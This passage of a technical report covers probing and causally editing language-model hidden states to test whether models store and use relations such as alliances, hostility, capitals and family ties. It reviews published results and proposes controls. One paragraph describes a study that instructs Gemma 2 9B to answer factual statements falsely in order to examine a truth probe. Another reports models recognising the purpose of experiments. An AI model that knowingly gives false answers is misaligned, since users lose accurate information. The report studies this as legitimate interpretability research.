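| One of each | Negative | 58% | 49% | 72% |
| Both negative | Positive | 78% | 69% | 87% |

With one positive and one negative side, the rule was wrong slightly more often than right on Slashdot. Its figures were higher for two negative sides, but having a common enemy still made a positive link less likely than average on both Epinions, where 85% of all links were positive, and Slashdot, where 77% were.

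A probe for stored relations can therefore be correct even when its output violates balance, for instance when a country is on good terms with two others that are at war. Researchers should score such a probe against the actual relations and check whether it gets the unbalanced triangles right. Balance is only a rule of thumb, so a probe that made every triangle balanced would get some relations wrong.

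Taking direction into account can even reverse the prediction. Suppose A rates B positively and B rates C positively. Balance theory predicts that C will rate A positively. But a positive rating may mean "this person ranks above me", in which case C ranks above A and should rate A negatively. Leskovec and colleagues found that negative ratings from C to A were much more common than expected by chance. Before testing a model for a rule, researchers need to know whether the labels express liking or rank.

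Evidence from models' behaviour is no more settled. *Large Language Models can Achieve Social Balance* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2024) had three copies of a model repeatedly revise their positive or negative ties to one another. Using the same revision method, Llama 3 70B reached balance in every run when the prompt called the ties "appraisals" but in only 19% of runs when it called them "opinions". Some of the models' explanations mentioned "cognitive dissonance", a term from the psychology of balance, so the models may have recognised the theory.

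*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of social simulations with language models, supports this suspicion. Six recent models, given only the instructions from 576 simulations, identified the purpose of the experiment 65% of the time on average. The researchers also repeated five experiments under stricter conditions, including not revealing the hypothesis, and found that effects such as social balance disappeared or reversed. A relation probe could have the same problem if its prompts resemble textbook examples about friends and enemies.

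### From synthetic models to ordinary text

The synthetic experiments show that transformers can learn inverses, composition and order, sometimes from suitable training data alone. They can also memorise the facts without learning these rules. Every family-tree model had perfect training accuracy, but only some could infer a missing father. A probe tested only on facts from the training data could miss that difference.

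Probes of models trained on synthetic data do not show how often models trained on ordinary text learn such rules. Synthetic data repeats the same few relations thousands of times without exceptions, whereas ordinary text is inconsistent and may mention a relation many times in one direction and never in the other. The family-tree paper leaves open whether large pretrained models contain similar bilinear structure, and considers it unlikely that one geometry covers all knowledge.

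Zhu and colleagues tested one model trained on ordinary text, the small version of GPT-2. It completed 6% of inverse relations and 8% of symmetric ones correctly. After further training on 50,000 synthetic sets, it got about 99% right. This improvement shows that a pretrained model can learn the rules from clean examples, but it doesn't show that the model had learned them from ordinary text. The low starting scores are not strong evidence about current models, since GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is far smaller than they are.

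A researcher could apply the composition test from the family-tree study to a current model using real facts. They would fit one matrix for "is the capital of" and another for "is a country in", multiply them, and test whether the product places capitals not used in the fitting on the right continent. Hidden states for cities and continents may be similar for other reasons, so the researcher should also try products that make no sense, such as "is the capital of" followed by "is the currency of". If these place the capitals just as well, the first product's accuracy does not come from composition.

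## Does the model use what the probe reads?

A model can encode a relation, and even the rules the relation follows, without using either to answer a question. Suppose a probe detects hostility between Velmora and Ostrand in the hidden state at the full stop, and the next question is whether Velmora will help Ostrand. The model can also use the states at "sanctions" and at the two names, so the state at the full stop may not affect the answer.

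*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches between what probes can read and what the model uses, in image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count accurately from the hidden states for the parts of the image that showed the objects, but replacing those states no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count.

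### Three ways to edit a hidden state

To test whether a model uses a direction, a researcher changes the hidden state along it, lets the remaining layers run, and checks the answer. Let v be a vector of length 1 that points from "negative" to "positive", such as the rescaled difference between the probe's weights for those two classes. The table shows three edits to the two-component example from the beginning of the report, where h = (2, −1) and the probe predicted "positive". In this example, v is about (0.71, −0.71).

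| Edit | Formula | New state | Probe's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the component | h − (v·h)v | (0.5, 0.5) | None (all three scores tie) |
| Add a fixed amount, here α = −4.24 | h + αv | (−1, 2) | Negative |
| Swap in the component from another state, here h* = (−1, 1) | h + (v·h* − v·h)v | (−0.5, 1.5) | Negative |

These edits change the probe's scores by construction, so only the model's own answer is evidence of use. (Diera and Scherp measured their edits on the probe's score, which is why they could not settle this question.)

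The usual control is an edit of the same size along a random direction. It tests whether any disturbance of that size would change the answer, but it is a weak control because a random direction mostly misses whatever the model uses. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given one, with a cosine similarity of typically about ±0.016. A stricter control edits a direction that a probe reads equally well but that is unrelated to the question, such as one for Velmora's location.

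*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compared several controls. The researchers told Gemma 2 9B to answer factual statements wrongly and studied a probe for whether a statement is true. Using a sparse autoencoder, they ranked the features of the hidden state by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction, and separately by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to them. The top 200 features in each ranking had only 22 in common.

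Removing 16 features that ranked highly both for the probe and for influence on the model's answer changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The larger effect of the shared features is partly expected, because the researchers selected them for their influence on the answer. The comparison between probe-only and random features is more informative, and it shows that removing the probe-only features had a larger effect but left most answers unchanged.

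A more accurate probe may be more likely to find a direction that the model uses. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studied directions that predict whether a model will abandon its answer. Removing directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, although the first score was well above chance. Removing one with a score of 0.778 cut the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three directions are too few to establish a threshold, but they show that a probe can have a statistically significant score and still find a direction the model does not use.

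### A linear map from subject to object

The best-known test of this kind for relations came from Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. They asked whether one linear map could stand in for the part of a model that gets from a subject, such as Miles Davis, to the object of a relation, such as the trumpet for "plays the instrument". Such a map is called a linear relational embedding, or LRE. They tested 47 relations, mainly on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and built each map in four steps:

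1. Let s be the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name, after some middle layer. Let o be the final hidden state, from which the model predicts the first token of the object. The model's computation between them is a function F, so o = F(s).
2. Near an example s₀, approximate this function by F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀). The matrix J, called the Jacobian, records how much each component of o changes when each component of s changes slightly.
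3. Average over eight examples to get W = mean(J_i) and b = mean(F(s_i) − J_i s_i).
4. For a new subject, compute LRE(s) = βWs + b.

If s and o had one component each, with F(3) = 10 and a slope of 2 at that point, b would be 10 − 2·3 = 4. With β = 1, the map would predict 2·4 + 4 = 12 for s = 4. In practice the averaged slopes were too small, so the researchers set β to 2.25 for GPT-J.

An ordinary probe learns whatever predicts the labels, whereas an LRE is derived from how the model responds to small changes in s. The LRE therefore describes what the model computes more directly. Hernandez and colleagues tested it in two ways.

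The first test, faithfulness, is how often the map and the full model predict the same first token for a new subject. It exceeded 60% for almost half of the relations and averaged 59%. The second, causality, runs the map backwards. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, they took the final state o′ for Cat Stevens, who plays the guitar, and changed s by

Δs = W†(o′ − o)

where W† is an approximate inverse that keeps only the strongest directions in W. An edit succeeded if "guitar" became the model's top prediction. The average success rate was 81%, with the layer and the number of directions chosen for each relation to make the edits work best.

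The researchers did not compare the edit with one in a random direction. The omission matters less than it would for a yes-or-no question, because to succeed the edit had to make one particular token the most probable in the whole vocabulary. They did compare it with replacing the whole state for Miles Davis with the one for Cat Stevens, and the edit worked about as well for the relations they plotted.

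Hernandez and colleagues found no good linear map for some relations. For a company's CEO, no method they tried exceeded 6% faithfulness, although GPT-J could name dozens of CEOs correctly. The worst results were for relations whose answers are names of people or companies. They suggest that these relations may have too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly in a single layer.

The maps also recovered information that the model had but did not use. Each of 11,891 prompts stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and GPT-J then had to complete the sentence a third time. Its first choice was the true answer 2% of the time. When the researchers applied the relation's map to the hidden state at the subject ("England" in this example), the true answer came first 54% of the time.

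### Later tests of the linear maps

Work from 2025 and 2026 confirms that linear maps can predict many answers but casts doubt on whether each map represents a relation. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied maps fitted to one relation to the subjects of others. Three maps, for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic, were largely interchangeable, each scoring about 65% on any of the three tasks. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties such as gender or country. (They trained their maps on the correct answers and scored them against those, so their figures are not comparable with faithfulness to the model.)

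The same check would be useful for relations between countries. If a map for "main ally of" also predicts main trading partners correctly, it may only be identifying closely connected countries.

Rohweder and colleagues combined the constant b from the map for "capital city" with the subject term βWs from the map for "largest city" and tested the hybrid map on 22 countries where the two cities differ. The hybrid gave the correct capital for 12 countries, as many as the original map, while the constant alone gave none. So the constant seems to determine which relation the map represents, and the matrix seems to supply more general information about the country. The evidence is limited to two pairs of related relations and small samples, and the reverse combination gave only 8 largest cities instead of 12.

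A relation may be linear even if an LRE approximates it poorly. Valer and colleagues tried LREs on the sentence properties they had trained probes on. The LREs failed to approximate the models' answers about language, tense and subjectivity, although the probes often succeeded. The two methods worked about equally well only for truthfulness. The LREs were also sensitive to settings such as β.

Linearity also depends on the type of relation. Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, found that grammatical relations, such as a verb and its past tense, were almost perfectly linear. Relations of meaning and fact were much less linear, especially where one item can have many partners. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) also reports that linear maps work very well for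 word forms.

Another reason this method suits signed relations poorly is that averaging can cancel out the slope. In the two-bloc example, the sign for countries i and j is u_i·u_j. Its slope with respect to u_i is u_j, which is +1 if the second country is in bloc A and −1 if it is in bloc B. The average slope over equal numbers of both is zero, so the map gives every first country the same answer. A researcher would need a separate map for each second country, or a starting hidden state that already combines the two countries.

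### Directions from inverted maps

Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2024), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, first released in 2023, used the inverse of an LRE to find directions for concepts such as "located in France". For an object with hidden state o, they calculated

v = mean(W†(o − b))

over several examples and scaled the result to length 1. They took o from an earlier layer than the last and averaged it over all the tokens of the object's name, so the method could tell "Bill Gates" from "Bill Clinton".

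They classified a city by choosing the country whose direction had the largest dot product with the city's hidden state. To change the model's answer from France to Germany, they subtracted the direction for France and added the one for Germany at every layer. They compared this with two ordinary methods: a linear support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary with the widest margin between classes, and an average of the hidden states for each answer.

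| Method | Llama 2 7B: correct classifications | Llama 2 7B: successful edits | GPT-J: correct classifications | GPT-J: successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted map | 81% | 78% | 81% | 84% |
| SVM | 73% | 69% | 75% | 76% |
| Average | 70% | 55% | 73% | 56% |

The inverted maps did best on both tests. Their advantage in classification is less certain for GPT-J, where the SVM did slightly better on two of the five data splits when every example counted equally. The standard for a successful edit was also lower than in the original LRE study, because the new answer only had to become more probable than the old one.

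A direction that classifies well can still be poor at changing the model's answers. On Llama 2, averaging classified almost as well as the SVM but was much worse at changing answers. Directions from earlier layers also changed more answers than those from later layers, although the later ones classified better.

Later evidence supports this. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical questions, found no correlation between a probe's confidence on a question and the effect of an edit (r = −0.002). It also found that 88% of the signal targeted by the edit overlapped with information the model needed for the task, and that erasing the concept lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. With this much overlap, an edit may change an answer only because it damages other information the model needs.

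### Moving a relation to another prompt

In *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024) copied hidden states from one prompt to another. For example, the first prompt might ask for the capital of France and the second for the currency of Germany. If the copied states contain only the relation, the second prompt should produce "Berlin". If they also contain the subject, it should produce "Paris".

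They copied the states at the last token of the prompt, from the first layer up to a chosen endpoint. The results for ten relations in Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers, depended sharply on that endpoint:

| Last layer copied | New relation, original subject ("Berlin") | Both from the first prompt ("Paris") |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0% | 0% |
| 5–8 | 2–8% | 0% |
| 9–17 | 82–91% | 3–9% |
| 18–32 | 2–6% | 87–98% |

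This is strong evidence that the model uses the copied states, because "Berlin" answers neither of the original questions. It also shows that, for a few layers, the model represents the requested relation largely separately from the subject. Rohweder and colleagues' hybrid maps suggest a similar separation.

The pattern was weaker in prompts that named the relation before the subject. It did not hold for grammatical relations such as past tense, where the subject had an effect from the first layer.

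In another experiment, the researchers inserted a relation into questions about something else. With "enemy" as the inserted relation, the model named the right enemy of a superhero about 73% of the time. Adding a correction to the prompt, such as "Actually, I am asking the capital city", worked only 8% of the time for this relation. But "enemy" here is the question the model has to answer, so the experiment does not show how the model represents that two given entities are enemies.

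### When an edit misleads

An edit can push a hidden state outside the range that occurs in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that this is common across many methods. Some published experiments multiplied a feature's value by as much as 15. Such an edit can be harmless, but it can also change the answer by activating parts of the network that play no role in ordinary processing. Even swapping values between two real states carries this risk, because it can combine values that never occur together.

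One safeguard is to measure how unusual the edited state is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, uses the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)]

where a is the edited state, μ is the average of normal states and Σ describes how their components vary together. An unusual combination of values gives a large distance even if each value is normal by itself. The distance also grows with the number of dimensions: a perfectly ordinary state with 4,096 components would typically score about 64. Researchers should therefore compare edited states with unedited ones that they did not use to estimate μ and Σ.

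Researchers disagree about how often edits work through such unused pathways. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews the disagreement and tests detection methods on models with artificial pathways that have no effect on normal prompts.

A null result is also hard to interpret, because the same information may exist elsewhere in the model. Hernandez and colleagues edited one token after one layer, so later tokens could still receive information about the original subject from earlier layers. They suggest that this leakage partly explains why edits in deeper layers worked less well. Chanin and colleagues edited every layer for this reason. In the running example, an edit at the full stop does not change the model's representation at the word "sanctions".

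The edit itself may also be too weak. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) first tested its editing method at the position where the model gives its answer. The method changed none of 400 answers even there, so the paper drew no conclusion about whether the model used the direction.

Replacing the whole hidden state with one from another prompt helps to separate these cases:

| Swapping the whole state | Swapping only the probe's direction | Likely interpretation |
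|---|---|---|
| Changes the answer | Changes the answer | The model uses the direction, if the controls have no such effect |
| Changes the answer | No change | The model uses something in this state, but the direction is not enough |
| No change | No change | The information may reach the answer by another route, or not matter |
| No change | Changes the answer | The edit may have created an unnatural state |

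### From hostile to friendly

A good test for a signed relation needs some questions whose answers should change and some whose answers should stay the same. Suppose the prompt is "Velmora lies west of Sarune. Its harvest failed this year. It is hostile to Kethia. It is also hostile to Ostrand." A second prompt replaces the last "hostile" with "friendly". At every token from that word to the end of the sentence, the researcher replaces the part of the model's activation that the probe reads with the corresponding part from the second prompt. The researcher does this at every layer, with a separate probe for each, to limit leakage.

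| Question | Answer before the edit | Answer after a successful edit |
|---|---|---|
| Will Velmora help Ostrand after an earthquake? | Unlikely | Likely |
| Will Velmora vote for sanctions against Ostrand? | Likely | Unlikely |
| Where is Velmora? | West of Sarune | No change |
| Did Velmora have a good harvest? | No | No change |
| Will Velmora help Kethia after an earthquake? | Unlikely | No change |
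| Will Ostrand help Velmora after an earthquake? | Not stated | May change |

The answers to the first two questions should change in opposite directions, so an edit that only makes the model answer "likely" more often will get one of them wrong. If the edit makes the model predict a better harvest, the direction probably encodes tone. If the edit makes the model describe Velmora as friendly to Kethia as well, the direction may encode Velmora's general attitude rather than its relation to Ostrand.

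The last question has no fixed answer, since friendship is often but not always mutual. The standard for this and the other questions is the model's answer to the unedited friendly prompt. Suppose that on the first question the model gives "likely" a probability of 10% with the hostile prompt and 90% with the friendly one. If the edit raises the 10% to 58%, it has produced 60% of the full change. A random direction that raises it to 12% has produced 2.5%. Tigges and colleagues' sentiment direction would be a stricter control than a random one.

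The researcher should also run the edit in reverse, from friendly to hostile, and try editing each of them to neutral. Editing to neutral may require a second direction, because neutral states need not lie on the line from hostile to friendly. A three-way probe depends on the differences between three scores, which generally involve two independent directions.
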